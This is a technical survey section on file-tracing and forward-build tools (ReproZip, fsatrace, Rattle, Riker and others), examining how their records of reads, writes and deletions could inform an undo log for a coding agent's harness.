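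Alice can reduce the problem by running more commands under `cde`, which adds their files to the same package. She can also copy whole directories. Guo made packages for six large applications, including Firefox and OpenOffice.org, by running each one once and then adding at most three directories. This took several minutes of work per application.

This weakness doesn't affect undoing a command, because the harness only has to reverse what the command did in that run. If `make config` read `settings.json` and wrote `src/config.h`, the harness doesn't need to know which files it would have used with other settings. The weakness does matter if the harness uses an old record to predict a new run. A test command that changed nothing yesterday may overwrite saved results today because the agent has since edited the tests, so the harness has to record every run.

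Some of CDE's remedies for incomplete packages would make a record less accurate. When `cde` copies an executable or a library, it also searches that file for text that looks like a file name and copies any files with those names. This helps Bob if the program needs one of them later, but a harness would be wrong to list them as files the command had read.

The package also doesn't show what the program did with each file. A file the program read looks the same as one it wrote or only checked with `stat`. If Alice packages two commands in the same directory, she can't tell afterwards which command used which file. A later packager, ReproZip, records the accesses first and copies the files in a separate step.

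## ReproZip: a database of processes and files

ReproZip records which process used each file and whether the process read or wrote it, information that a CDE package lacks. Its developers at New York University released the first versions in 2014. Like CDE, ReproZip traces a Linux program with ptrace so that someone else can run the program on another machine, but it copies the program's files only after the run has ended. The newest *reprozip* version that Debian and Anaconda list is 1.3.2, and the project was still active in February 2026.

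### Trace, edit, pack

A user could pack the earlier example with two commands:

```
reprozip trace make config
reprozip pack config.rpz
```

The first command runs `make config` under ptrace and stores what it observes in an SQLite database, a single file that other programs can query with SQL. When make finishes, ReproZip writes a text file, `config.yml`, that lists the files to pack. The user can edit this list, for example to remove a large dataset or a file of passwords. The second command copies the listed files into `config.rpz`. On the other machine, a companion program, reprounzip, can set up the package in a plain directory, a virtual machine or a Docker container.

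The user can trace further commands into the same database with the `--continue` option. ReproZip numbers each command as a separate *run*, and the recipient can repeat any run on its own.

### Which process wrote this file?

The database has three tables, which ReproZip's *Trace Database Schema* describes:

- `processes` has a row for every process and thread, with its parent, start time and exit code.
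- `executed_files` has a row for every program that a process started, with its arguments, environment variables and working directory.
- `opened_files` has a row for every successful file access, with the path, the process, the time and a *mode*.

The mode is a sum of flags: 1 for reading, 2 for writing, 4 for use as a working directory, 8 for requesting the file's attributes, and 16 for accessing a symbolic link itself rather than its target.

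For `make config`, the main rows would look like this, without the timestamps and the many libraries:

```
processes        id   run_id   parent   exitcode
                 1    0        NULL     0
                 2    0        1        0

executed_files   process   name
                 1         /usr/bin/make
                 2         /usr/bin/python3

opened_files     process   name                                      mode
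                 1         /home/ana/project/Makefile                1
                 2         /home/ana/project/tools/gen_config.py     1
                 2         /home/ana/project/settings.json           1
                 2         /home/ana/project/src/config.h            2
```

To find out which process wrote `config.h`, the user can search for accesses with the write flag, and then for the last program that the same process had started by that time:

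```
SELECT o.run_id, o.process,
       (SELECT e.name FROM executed_files e
        WHERE e.process = o.process
          AND e.timestamp <= o.timestamp
        ORDER BY e.timestamp DESC LIMIT 1) AS program
FROM opened_files o
WHERE o.name = '/home/ana/project/src/config.h'
  AND (o.mode & 2) <> 0
ORDER BY o.timestamp;
```

The result is run 0, process 2, `/usr/bin/python3`. The arguments in the same row of `executed_files` identify the script. The parent of process 2 is process 1, which has no parent, so process 1 is the command that the user traced.

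The query sometimes returns no program, because a process can open files before it starts one. If a shell runs `python3 report.py > out.txt`, it usually creates a child process, which opens `out.txt` and only then starts Python. In that case, the user has to look up the parent process, which is the shell. The query also can't separate two tasks within one long-lived process, which is the problem BuildFS addresses.

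Debian's *database.c* shows that the `id` column holds the database's own number for a process rather than the one Linux assigned. Linux reuses process numbers, so the same number could refer to two unrelated programs in a long agent session.

ReproZip doesn't log failed accesses, so its record of `make config` lacks the negative dependency on `settings.local.json`. None of the five flags stands for a deletion, so the database can't show that the script deleted `src/config_old.h`. Renames are also hard to represent, because `opened_files` has no column that connects an old name with a new one.

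ReproZip's list of system calls needs as much upkeep as those of the other tracers. According to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of ReproZip*, some systems made `openat` calls in a form that ReproZip did not recognise before version 1.0.12, and files were missing from the trace. The notes also describe an earlier bug that assigned some files to the wrong process when a script's first line named its interpreter. Version 1.2, which piwheels' *reprounzip* dates to February 2023, added nine calls to the list, including `openat2` and `clone3`, both of which fabricate still misses.

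ReproZip can report some of the gaps in its records. When a program uses certain calls that ReproZip doesn't handle, versions 0.7.2 and later display the part of the path that they could read from the call. A harness could save these messages to mark a record as incomplete.

### Packages, inputs and outputs

Even a small Python script opens hundreds of files, and most of them belong to Python itself. To make the list readable, ReproZip looks up each file in the system's package manager on Debian, Fedora and related distributions. `config.yml` then lists each file under the package it came from, with the package's version and the total size of the files used. Everything else goes under `other_files`.

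If the user sets `packfiles` to false for a package, reprounzip will try to install that package on the other machine. This makes the bundle smaller, but the other machine may get a different version, and ReproZip warns that the experiment may then not work correctly.

ReproZip also guesses which files are the experiment's main inputs and outputs, so that the recipient can replace the inputs and retrieve the results. Snyk's *How to use the reprozip.reprozip.tracer.trace.TracedFile.ONLY_READ function in reprozip* reproduces the code. A file counts as an input of a run if the run only read it, did not execute it, and it is an ordinary file outside the system directories. An output is an ordinary file that the run wrote without reading it first. ReproZip also leaves some file types, such as `.py`, out of the inputs. For `make config`, the guess would look roughly like this:

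```
inputs_outputs:
- name: Makefile
  path: /home/ana/project/Makefile
  read_by_runs: [0]
- name: settings.json
  path: /home/ana/project/settings.json
  read_by_runs: [0]
- name: config.h
  path: /home/ana/project/src/config.h
  written_by_runs: [0]
```

These rules suit an experiment that reads data and writes results to new files. They fail when a program puts the date in the name of its output, because reprounzip later looks for the old name. They also omit any file that a run read and then changed, since it satisfies neither rule. If a coding agent runs a script that reads `main.c`, replaces a function name and saves the file, the list would leave out `main.c`, the file the user most wants to see.

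### Files that change during the run

Because ReproZip copies files after the run, it can only copy what is on disk by then. Its code gives each file a status according to the order in which the run first read and wrote it, as Snyk's *How to use the reprozip.reprozip.tracer.trace.TracedFile.WRITTEN function in reprozip* shows. The status determines what goes into the package:

| What the run did with the file | What ReproZip packs by default |
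|---|---|
| only read it | the file as it is at packing time |
| only requested its attributes | the file as it is at packing time |
| wrote it first, and perhaps read it later | nothing |
| read it first and wrote it later | the final version, after a warning |

If a script updates a running total in `total.txt`, as in the CDE example, the package therefore contains only the new total.

After the run, ReproZip warns the user that some files were read and then written, and adds, "We will only pack the final version of the file". It also advises that reproducible experiments shouldn't change their input files. Since version 1.3 it prints the warning in red, but by the time the user reads it, the script has already replaced the old total. ReproZip logs the names of the affected files at a more detailed level, which it seems to show only with `-v`.

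ReproZip's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that ReproZip does not save the state of files, so if an experiment modifies a database, the package contains the modified data.

ReproZip gives no warning about a file if the run's first access to it was a write. It treats the file as one that the run created and will create again. But if a script adds a line to an existing `history.log` without reading it, ReproZip seems to treat that file the same way. The package would then contain neither the old log nor the new one.

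The same problem can arise between two runs. In one of ReproZip's tests, which Snyk's *How to use the reprozip.common.FILE_READ function in reprozip* reproduces, the first run reads a file and the second run writes to it. ReproZip packs only the version that the second run left behind, so a recipient who repeats just the first run would give it that later version instead of the one it originally read.

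A user can also cause a mismatch without rerunning anything. ReproZip's guide tells users not to change any file that the experiment used until they have packed it. A scientist can follow this advice for a few minutes, but an agent's next step often edits files that a command has just used. A harness that saved files at the end of a session would therefore save almost none of the versions it needs.

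The status names would still be useful in a harness. "Read, then written" describes most edits to existing source files, and "written first" describes both new files and files that a command overwrote without reading them. To tell new files from overwritten ones, the harness has to check whether the file existed before the command opened it.

Saving pre-images during the run can be fast. The debugger rr, which records a program so that a developer can replay it, saves files as it records. According to O'Callahan (2017), rr uses *reflinks* where the filesystem supports them. A reflink is a copy that shares disk space with the original until either changes, so it is nearly as quick to make as a hard link but keeps its own contents. On other filesystems, rr sometimes uses hard links instead, and a later change to the file can then invalidate the recording.

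rr makes a new copy each time a program maps a file into memory, because it has no fast way to tell whether the file has changed since the last copy. A trace therefore appears to contain many large duplicates. A separate command, `rr pack`, later computes a hash of each file and removes the duplicates. A harness could divide the work in the same way, with a quick copy before each change and the slower hashing once the agent is idle.

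### Servers outside the traced process tree

Like tup, ReproZip does not record work that an already running server does for a command, because ptrace follows only the traced command and the processes it starts.

ReproZip's own example is `service mysql start`. The `service` tool may pass the request to init, the process that manages the computer's services, and init then starts the MySQL database. In that case, ReproZip packs the `service` tool but nothing that init does. On many Linux systems the service manager is systemd, and according to the documentation, ReproZip and systemd "currently do not get along well". Version 1.3 displays a warning if a traced process connects to systemd.

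The recommended way to trace an experiment that uses a local server is to run ReproZip on a script that starts the server, runs the experiment and then stops the server, so that all three steps belong to the same process tree. ReproZip cannot trace a server on another machine. The user can trace the client, but the recipient can repeat the experiment only while the remote server is still available. ReproZip also cannot trace an experiment across several machines, although users can trace each part separately.

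The recommended script in ReproZip's MySQL example has to run as root. One obstacle for ordinary users is that Linux withholds extra privileges from programs like `sudo` while an unprivileged process is tracing them. ReproZip has warned about this since version 1.0.13, because users were confused when their runs failed. If an agent worked from an ordinary account under a ptrace recorder, `sudo apt install graphviz` would fail for the same reason, and the agent might waste several steps looking for a fault in the package or the password settings.

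Work by existing servers is common in software projects. Suppose an agent runs this command to clear out test data:

```
psql -c "DELETE FROM users"
```

The PostgreSQL server may have started days earlier, so a trace of `psql` would show that it read some settings but would not contain the deletion. Starting the server inside the trace, as ReproZip recommends, is rarely practical, because the user and other programs may already rely on the running server.

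A harness could at least detect the connection. Version 1.3 of ReproZip stores the UNIX sockets a program used, which are addresses for communication between programs on the same machine. A harness that recorded these and any network connections could label the command's record as possibly incomplete. The connection alone would not show whether the server changed anything, since a command that only counts the users connects in the same way.

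Tracing the server itself would be of limited help. ReproZip warns that a database's storage format makes it hard to control which data gets packaged, and suggests adding the whole data directory. An undo based on these files could also reverse other users' changes, and replacing the files while the server is running could damage the database. For an important database, the harness would do better to back it up with the database's own tools before the agent starts.

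### Sciunit and CARE

In *Documenting Computing Environments for Reproducible Experiments*, Chuah, Deeds and colleagues (2019) group ReproZip with two other tracing packagers, CARE and their own Sciunit. Sciunit copies each file during the run, as CDE does. If a script reads `total.txt` before changing it, a real copy made at that read should contain the old total, although the paper doesn't test this case.

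Sciunit also keeps a log with a time, a process number, the type of system call and a path on each line. Chuah and colleagues used these logs to generate Dockerfiles, the recipes from which Docker builds a container. All ten of their C and C++ projects ran under Sciunit, but only seven ran in their Docker containers. Most of the projects that gave wrong results had a networking component, and the log doesn't include network events. The sample is small, but it supports ReproZip's advice to treat network connections as a warning sign.

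The logs also listed far more than a person would. The developers of pySUMMA, a Python tool for a water-cycle model, named seven packages it needs. Chuah and colleagues' method identified 60, including five of the seven. One of the two it left out, `jupyterthemes`, appeared in the log only because Python had checked for it. Sciunit's log doesn't distinguish such a check from actual use, so Chuah and colleagues inferred the difference from patterns in the paths. They say that finer tracing could determine whether a program read a file's contents, but would add overhead.

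ReproZip's mode column records some of this difference, since it has a separate flag for requests for a file's attributes. A harness could use that flag to avoid the kind of false dependency that tup records under FUSE-T, but the flag would not help when a program opens a file for reading and then reads nothing.

### What an agent's log could take from ReproZip

The process table would be a good basis for an agent's log. The harness could start a new run for each shell command and link it to the agent step that requested it. The run number in the row for a change to `config.h` would then identify the step that caused it. The harness could also use the parent column to explain to the user that the agent ran make, which ran Python, which overwrote the header.

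The exit codes of individual processes are also useful. In `python3 tools/gen_config.py | tee build.log`, most shells by default report only the exit code of `tee`. If the script fails halfway, the harness receives a zero and might treat the command as successful. The process table would contain the script's own exit code and the files it had opened.

But a harness should not copy the way ReproZip assigns accesses to runs. Although every row has a run number, the code that writes `config.yml` sorts the accesses by time and moves to the next run when it reaches that run's start time. This works when runs don't overlap. If an agent starts a web server in one command and tests it in another, the server's later writes would be assigned to the test. The stored run number would link them to the command that started the server.

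Sorting by time could also fail after a restart. The timestamps come from a clock that, on Linux, resets when the computer boots, so a command traced after a reboot could appear older than one from the day before. The timestamps give the order of events within a session but not the time of day. A harness that resumes old sessions should therefore also store the date and time.

ReproZip saves the trace in one database transaction and commits it at the end. If something kills the tracer before then, SQLite discards the unfinished transaction, including every access recorded during that run. A ReproZip user can trace the program again, but a harness needs the record of the first run. The harness would have to commit each pre-image and its log entry before allowing the change, which would slow down commands that change many files.

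ReproZip stores its observations in the database and the user's decisions in `config.yml`, and `reprozip reset` restores the original list. A harness could likewise show an editable list for choosing what to undo, letting the user deselect files or mark caches to ignore without altering the underlying record. It could also group files to keep a long list manageable. After `npm install`, for example, a user might see one line for each package in `node_modules` and a separate line for `package-lock.json`.

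The harness would have to save the pre-images before the user made any of these choices. It should also suggest undoing all of a command's changes together, because restoring only some of the files can leave the project in a mismatched state.

Finally, the log can contain secrets. `executed_files` stores the full environment of every program, and developers often put passwords and access keys in environment variables. A ReproZip user can delete a variable from `config.yml`, but the package also includes the trace, where the value seems to remain. An agent's log could collect the same key hundreds of times in a day. The harness doesn't need these values to undo a file change, so it could store only the variables' names.

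## Rattle and Riker: build scripts whose dependencies come only from traces

A coding agent's shell session is a list of commands in the order the agent ran them, with no record of which files each command used. A *forward build system* accepts such a list as the whole build script. The programmer writes the commands in an order that works, and the system traces them to find their dependencies. Two examples are fabricate and memoize. Make, by contrast, starts from the finished program and works backwards through handwritten rules.

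Rattle and Riker, two later forward build systems, have capabilities that an undo feature needs and fabricate lacks. Rattle defines when two commands in a list interfere. Riker records directories, links and failed lookups as well as ordinary files, and it can check whether what a command observed is still true.

### How Rattle uses a list of commands

*Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) presents Rattle as a successor to memoize. A Rattle script is a Haskell program that passes commands to Rattle one at a time. The script may choose each command based on the result of the last one, so Rattle has no list of commands in advance. For example, a script can list the `.c` files in a directory and then compile each one. A harness also has no such list, because the model chooses each command after reading the output of the previous one.

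Like fabricate, Rattle hashes the files that each command read and wrote, and skips the command on the next build if all the hashes still match. It can also store the output files. If the inputs match an earlier run but the outputs don't, Rattle copies the stored outputs into place instead of running the command.

The stored hash of an input is wrong if somebody changes the file while the command is using it, a problem that fabricate has too. Spall and colleagues point out that a tool can detect this by hashing the file and then checking that its modification time is earlier than the start of the command. A harness could use the same check to mark a read as uncertain, for example when the user saves a settings file during a test run.

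### Three commands and three hazards

Suppose a build script contains these commands, and `main.c` includes `config.h`:

```
gcc -c util.c
cp debug.h config.h
gcc -c main.c
```

| Command | Project files it reads | Files it writes |
|---|---|---|
| `gcc -c util.c` | `util.c` | `util.o` |
| `cp debug.h config.h` | `debug.h` | `config.h` |
| `gcc -c main.c` | `main.c`, `config.h` | `main.o` |

On the first build, Rattle runs the commands in order. On later builds it *speculates*, starting commands before the script reaches them so that several can run at once. While gcc compiles `util.c`, Rattle can run `cp`, because the record of the last build shows that the two commands have no files in common. It has to wait for `cp` to finish before it compiles `main.c`, which needs `config.h`. When the script reaches a command Rattle has already run, Rattle skips it.

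A record of the last build can mislead Rattle if the script has changed since. Rattle therefore checks for three kinds of interference, which Spall and colleagues call *hazards*:

- In a *read-write hazard*, a command writes to a file that an earlier command has read. Suppose the programmer swaps the last two lines while an old `config.h` is in the project. gcc compiles `main.c` with the old header, and then `cp` replaces the header, so `main.o` is already out of date when the build ends.
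- In a *write-write hazard*, two commands write to the same file. If the programmer adds `cp release.h config.h` at the top of the script, the second copy replaces the first. On the next build Rattle finds that the first command's output has changed and runs it again, and then it has to run the second one again too.
- In a *speculative-write-read hazard*, a speculated command writes to a file, and a command in the script reads that file before the script has requested the speculated command. Suppose the programmer deletes the `cp` line and writes `config.h` by hand. While gcc is compiling `util.c`, Rattle may run `cp` anyway, because the last build included it. gcc then compiles `main.c` with the wrong header.

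If two commands interfere without any speculation, Rattle reports an error and the programmer has to correct the script. If speculation might be the cause, Rattle restarts the build without speculating.

Restarting doesn't fix the third case, because `cp` has overwritten the handwritten header and Rattle has no copy of the original to restore. Spall and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a speculated command that appends a line to `main.c`. They expect it to be very rare, since Rattle only runs commands that the programmer once put in the script, and they think a user could usually repair the file easily. That seems reasonable for compilers, but it would be a poor assumption for an agent, whose past commands may include `rm` or `git checkout`.

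Spall and colleagues also argue that a build with no hazards is stable, so running it again changes nothing. In such a build, only one command writes each file, and every command that reads the file runs later. The contents of every output therefore depend only on the project's source files, and any other hazard-free order of the same commands gives the same result. *Forward Build Systems, Formally* (2022) turned this argument into a formal model and found that Rattle itself fails to detect some speculative hazards. The model assumes a corrected version of Rattle.

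### Hazards in an agent's session

Read-write and write-write hazards are mistakes in a build script but routine in an agent's session. An agent that runs the tests, edits `main.c` and runs the tests again has written to a file that an earlier command read, so a harness that treated this as an error would stop almost every session.

The definitions are still useful when a user wants to undo one step and keep the later ones. A harness could look for files that both steps used:

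| Earlier step | Later step | If the user undoes only the earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| wrote `config.h` | wrote `config.h` | restoring the old file discards the later change as well |
| wrote `config.h` | read `config.h` | the later step's result no longer matches the header |
| read `config.h` | wrote `config.h` | the two steps don't conflict over this file |

The harness could also use the last row to tell the user when a passing test result applies to an older version of the code, for example if the agent edited `main.c` after a test run that read it.

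Rattle's traces show which files a command accessed but not when it accessed them, which limits how precise such checks can be. Rattle therefore requires a command that writes a file to finish before any command that reads the file starts. This rule is impractical for an agent that has a web server running in the background. If the agent edits `config.h` while the server runs, the trace doesn't show whether the server read the file before or after the edit. ReproZip's timestamps could often show which happened first.

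Some shared files also cause conflicts that don't matter. Spall and colleagues wrote a program that installs Haskell packages, and many of its commands both read and wrote a lock file called `package.cache.lock`. They configured Rattle to ignore such files when it checks for hazards. A harness would need a similar list of files to ignore.

### What Rattle's evaluation measured

Spall and colleagues first timed a script that compiles two C files and links them, with gcc modified to pause for a second each time it started. Using two threads, Make took 2.18 seconds for the first build and Rattle took 3.28, because Rattle had no earlier run to base its speculation on. When both C files changed, Make took 2.22 seconds and Rattle took 2.20.

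They then measured the overhead by building fsatrace, the tool that Rattle uses for tracing, with more and more of Rattle switched on. Rattle borrows the code that starts commands from Shake, an earlier build system by Mitchell:

| Setup | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Make, one thread | 1.19 s | 9.96 s |
| Shake's code, no tracing | 1.17 s | 10.58 s |
| Shake's code with fsatrace | 1.23 s | 12.66 s |
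| Rattle with all features | 1.27 s | 14.53 s |

Rattle's total overhead was 7% on Linux, nearly all of it from tracing, and 46% on Windows. Tracing was also the largest part on Windows, but Rattle spent time there resolving different spellings of the same path too, since `C:\windows` and `C:\Windows` usually name one directory. A recorder for agents would have to do the same, or it might list one changed file twice.

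The comparison also exposed a fault in fsatrace's own Makefile. On Linux it compiles some source files twice with different options, and both compilations write their dependency list to the same file, such as `shm.d`. Spall and colleagues call this a genuine problem because an unlucky build could corrupt that file.

Finally, they used Make and Rattle to build a series of past versions of five projects: fsatrace, the database Redis, the editor Vim, the terminal program tmux and the JavaScript runtime Node.js. Most rebuilds took about the same time with either tool. Make was nearly four times faster for the first build of Node.js with four threads, for the same reason as in the small test. Rattle was faster for small changes to Node.js because Make regenerated some files every time. Rattle's best time was 12 seconds, and Make's was 35. In Vim, Rattle detected that all the object files depended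 on a header missing from Make's list. Make didn't recompile them, which by luck seems to have done no harm.

On Redis, Rattle was about 10% slower than Make until Spall and colleagues turned off copying outputs into Rattle's store. This gives a rough idea of how much saving every file a command writes would slow a harness, although pre-images would be a different set of files.

All five projects are mostly C or C++ code built with ordinary compilers. Spall and colleagues report that gaps in tracing caused no serious problems in the examples they tried, but these projects would rarely have run into the main gap on Linux.

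### What fsatrace records and misses

fsatrace inserts a library into a command to log its calls to the C library, the method that tup abandoned. Google's operating system project Fuchsia maintains its own version. According to Fuchsia's *fsatrace*, this version is for builds with as many as 200,000 or more actions, hundreds of which can run at once. Fuchsia's *hermetic actions* describes using file tracing to check build actions, much as BuildXL compares a command's accesses with its declarations.

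Fuchsia's *Filesystem Access Tracer* lists the operations that fsatrace can record: reads, writes, moves, deletions, requests for a file's attributes, and changes to its timestamps. For the earlier `make config` example, the main lines would look like this:

```
r|/home/ana/project/Makefile
r|/home/ana/project/tools/gen_config.py
r|/home/ana/project/settings.json
w|/home/ana/project/src/config.h
d|/home/ana/project/src/config_old.h
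```

Here `r` marks a read, `w` a write and `d` a deletion, although one list in the documentation swaps `r` and `w`. fabricate would have missed the deletion. fsatrace records a move on a single line with both the new and the old path, so the trace includes the name needed to undo `mv util.py helpers.py`. But the lines contain no times or process numbers, so a harness couldn't use them to identify which program inside a long script made a change.

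The processes send these lines to fsatrace through a named pipe. Zhuang's *Use fifo for IPC instead of shm* introduced the pipe in April 2022 to replace a fixed-size block of memory, so that memory use would grow with the number of accesses. In Fuchsia's current source code, fsatrace reads the pipe until every process has closed its end, and only then writes the trace to disk. If an agent's command leaves a web server running, fsatrace would therefore probably not finish until the server stops. If something kills fsatrace first, the trace is lost, as it is with ReproZip.

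The larger problem is that some programs never use the inserted library. Spall and colleagues list the main cases:

- On Linux, fsatrace misses the file accesses of statically linked programs and of programs that make system calls directly, which Go programs typically do.
- On macOS, security rules stop fsatrace from inserting its library into system programs, including the C compiler that Apple supplies.
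- On Windows, fsatrace can't follow a 64-bit program that a 32-bit program started, a case that BuildXL handles.

The Linux gap would affect agents working on Go projects. For example, the command `gofmt -w main.go` rewrites a source file in the standard Go style, but gofmt is itself a Go program, so fsatrace would not record the write.

On macOS, Spall and colleagues suggest installing a compiler from another source, such as the package manager Nix. But the copies of `rm`, `mv` and `sed` that come with macOS are system programs too, so a recorder would still miss some of the most common ways an agent changes files from the shell. The fsatrace documentation instead tells users of versions after OS X 10.10 to disable System Integrity Protection, the feature that enforces these rules, at their own risk. Few users would turn off a security feature that protects the whole computer to get a better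 undo.

### Detecting a program that never loads the C library

fsatrace originally opened its pipe and waited for the traced process to open the other end. A program that didn't load the C library would never do that, because the inserted library would never run. A later change, Fuchsia's *Poll the fifo once before reading to detect when a process never loads libc*, makes fsatrace wait for at most two seconds. If no process has sent anything by then, fsatrace exits with an error and explains that the program probably doesn't link to the C library dynamically. The change includes a test with a tiny program that makes one system call and exits, and the test passes only if fsatrace reports a failure.

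This is an improvement, since an empty trace would otherwise look like the trace of a command that touched no files. An agent's recorder should likewise report when it could not observe a program. But fsatrace checks only once per run, for the first process to send anything, which is much too weak for an agent.

The error message warns users against wrapping the program in a shell, as in `bash -c "exec my_program"`. Bash loads the C library and opens the pipe, so the error goes away, but the trace still lacks `my_program`'s file accesses. Harnesses normally run an agent's commands through a shell. If an agent runs `gofmt -w main.go` this way, the check passes and the trace contains files that bash read, but doesn't show that `main.go` changed.

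A harness could instead check each process. The inserted library can intercept the calls that start new programs, so the copy in bash could report that bash is about to start gofmt. If gofmt then sends no message, the harness can mark the command's record as incomplete and name gofmt as the cause. This check would still miss a program that loads the C library but makes some system calls directly, because the inserted library would report that it had loaded but could not intercept file accesses made through those calls.

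Comparing the directory before and after the command would cover more of these cases. If `main.go` changed but the trace contains no write to it, either the trace is incomplete, or the user or another program changed the file. The harness could list the change as unattributed instead of leaving it out.

The fsatrace function that makes the check neither stops the program nor waits for it to end, so the program may still be changing files after fsatrace has reported a failure. This is a nuisance for a build, but a coding agent's harness that told the model the command had failed might lead it to run the same command twice.

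### BigBro and Riker's combined tracer

BigBro, a library by David Roundy, runs a command and reports which files it read or changed. On Linux it uses ptrace, which Roundy had once proposed for tup, so it can also trace Go programs and statically linked ones. For that reason, Spall and colleagues planned to add it to Rattle as an alternative to fsatrace. Roundy uses it in his forward build system, Fac.

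But ptrace is slower. *Riker* (Curtsinger and Barowy, 2022) reduces the slowdown by combining ptrace with an inserted library. Riker intercepts 75 system calls, compared with CDE's 48, and a filter in the kernel lets all other calls run without stopping. The inserted library handles frequent calls such as `open` and `stat`, passing their arguments to Riker through shared memory to avoid a ptrace stop, while ptrace handles the other intercepted calls.

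In a build of memcached, a caching server written in C, the library handled 95% of the calls. Curtsinger and Barowy also built memcached with Rattle, so the cost of the methods can be compared on one project:

| Tracing method | Added time for a full build |
|---|---|
| Rattle, inserted library only | less than 1% |
| Riker, ptrace with the kernel filter | 16.9% |
| Riker, inserted library and ptrace | 7.8% |

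BuildXL and Gentoo also use both methods, but they choose one for each program. Riker uses both on the same program, with ptrace as a fallback for any listed call that the library doesn't handle. All of a Go program's file calls would go through ptrace, so it would run more slowly, but its changes should still be in the record. For a harness on Linux, this is better than Rattle's approach, because a missing change is much worse than an extra second on a build.

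### Riker's filesystem model

Riker stores a trace as a series of statements in a small language called TraceIR. Some statements describe what a command observed, and others describe what it changed. For the Python script in `make config`, the transcript would look roughly like this, leaving out Python's own files:

```
r1 = SpecialRef(py, CWD)
r2 = PathRef(py, r1, "settings.local.json", r--)
ExpectResult(py, r2, ENOENT)
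r3 = PathRef(py, r1, "settings.json", r--)
ExpectResult(py, r3, SUCCESS)
MatchMetadata(py, r3, [uid=100, perms=rw-r--r--])
MatchContent(py, r3, [hash=...])
r4 = PathRef(py, r1, "src/config.h", -w- truncate create)
ExpectResult(py, r4, SUCCESS)
UpdateContent(py, r4, [hash=...])
r5 = PathRef(py, r1, "src", ---)
ExpectResult(py, r5, SUCCESS)
RemoveDirEntry(py, r5, "config_old.h")
```

`SpecialRef` gives the starting point, here the current directory, and `PathRef` looks up a path from there. The transcript includes the result of each lookup, so it also records the failed search for `settings.local.json`. Curtsinger and Barowy call this kind of negative dependency an anti-dependency. The last line records the deletion.

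Riker models files separately from their names. A directory is a list of entries that point to files, and a statement can add or remove an entry. Riker can therefore represent a hard link as a second entry for the same file. If a program creates an unnamed temporary file and later links it into a directory, Riker could describe this as a new file followed by a new entry. Symbolic links have their own statement, and a lookup can be set not to follow them.

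Riker also treats a directory's list of names as content. If a command expands `*.c` and somebody later adds `z.c`, Riker detects that the list has changed. This covers the case Haggerty raised with fabricate, where a new object file should have gone into a library. Riker models pipes too. In `python3 tools/gen_config.py | tee build.log`, the transcript connects the script to `tee`, so a harness could show the user that the text in `build.log` came from the script.

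Curtsinger and Barowy show why this detail matters with three commands that Rattle handles wrongly:

```
gcc prog.c
mkdir dir
mv a.out dir
```

gcc writes a program called `a.out`, and `mv` moves it into a new directory. The first build works. After a change to `prog.c`, Rattle runs gcc again and leaves the new `a.out` in the current directory, with the old program still in `dir`, because Rattle doesn't model directories. Rattle also fails on the build of the language Lua, which runs `ranlib`, a tool that modifies a file it reads. Rattle assumes that build commands don't depend on a file they also rewrite. An agent breaks that assumption with every `sed -i`.

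### Deciding which commands to rerun

A Riker build script can be a single line such as `gcc -o program *.c`. When gcc runs, it starts other programs. `cc1` compiles each source file, `as` turns the result into an object file and `ld` links the object files. Riker records each of these as a separate command and can rerun one without the others.

To update a build, Riker works in passes:

1. It goes through the saved transcript in order and checks each statement against a model of the filesystem in memory, which it fills in from the disk as needed.
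2. If a result differs from the recorded one, Riker marks that command to run. If nothing differs, Riker *emulates* the command by applying its recorded changes to the model.
3. In the next pass, it runs the marked commands under tracing and replaces their old statements with new ones.
4. It repeats this until a pass finds no further changes, and then writes the emulated changes to the disk.

Suppose a project contains `main.c`, `x.c` and `y.c`, and the user adds a comment to `x.c`. In the first pass, the content of `x.c` no longer matches, so Riker marks the `cc1` command that read it. That command runs and produces the same assembly code as before. The checks for `as` and `ld` therefore still succeed, so Riker runs neither.

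A build can also change state that its earlier commands observed. For example, gcc checks at the start whether `program` exists. On the first build it doesn't, but the linker then creates it, so the same check would give a different result on the next build. Riker avoids an unnecessary rerun by storing a second set of acceptable results, recorded just after the build ends.

A harness shouldn't rerun an agent's commands automatically, since repeating `git push` or a script that sends email could do harm. But it could still use the checks to find conflicts after an undo. In the earlier example where an undo restored `settings.local.json`, the check on the third line of the transcript would fail, because a lookup that originally failed would now succeed. The same check works for a restored directory entry or a changed permission, without special code for each kind of conflict.

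### Cached files as pre-images

To rerun only the linker, Riker needs the object files from the other commands, so it caches the files, directories and symbolic links that commands produce. Caching is harder because gcc reuses one temporary file, which Curtsinger and Barowy call `tmp.s`, for every source file. Riker keeps a separate copy of each version and uses the order of the transcript to choose the right one.

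Some of these copies could serve as pre-images. If one command writes `config.h` and a later command overwrites it, the version from the first command is in the cache, and a harness could restore it. But in the transcripts Curtsinger and Barowy print, Riker marks `x.c` as not cached, and it seems to keep only a hash of source files. If a command edited `x.c` in place, Riker could show that the file had changed but could not restore the old text.

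A harness would therefore have to copy a file before the agent first changes it. After that, it could save the new version at the end of each step and use it as the pre-image for the next step, as long as it checks that the user hasn't edited the file in between. It would also need to keep old versions longer than Riker, which deletes a cached file once the transcript no longer refers to it.

### What Riker's evaluation measured

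Curtsinger and Barowy built 14 projects with Riker on a four-core Linux machine. They wrote new build scripts for seven of them and ran the existing builds of the other seven under Riker. The median overhead for a full build was 8.8%, or 1.2 seconds. Overhead was highest for projects such as autoconf and coreutils, which build many small programs. Riker added about three minutes, or 4%, to the 77-minute full build of the compiler project LLVM. With four parallel jobs the overhead rose to 22.2%, probably because Riker occupies a processor core while it waits for events.

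Transcripts ranged from 2 MB for autoconf, which builds in 1.2 seconds, to 264 MB for LLVM. Storage could become a problem for an agent that runs a large build many times a day, but a harness could discard most of the reads from older steps and keep the changes.

When nothing had changed, Riker took a median of 220 milliseconds to check its saved transcript, compared with 5 milliseconds for the original build tools. For LLVM, the check took 11.3 seconds. A harness could therefore run the same kind of check after most undos without a noticeable delay.

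Curtsinger and Barowy also rebuilt six projects at each of 100 successive versions. In the projects other than SQLite, whose build combines all the source code into one file, the original tools saved 74.7% of the time that full builds would have taken. Riker saved 70.1%, with no handwritten dependencies. On memcached, Riker cut build time by 78% using a five-command script, while Rattle cut it by 25% using a direct translation of that script. The Rattle script would have needed 63 separate commands to match Riker.

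The evidence that Riker's record is complete is more limited. Every project passed the same tests as it did with its original build tool. For the six projects with rebuilds, this means Riker rarely if ever left an important file out of date. For the other eight, Curtsinger and Barowy tested only full builds, which run every command regardless of the record, so a gap in the record would not have affected the result.

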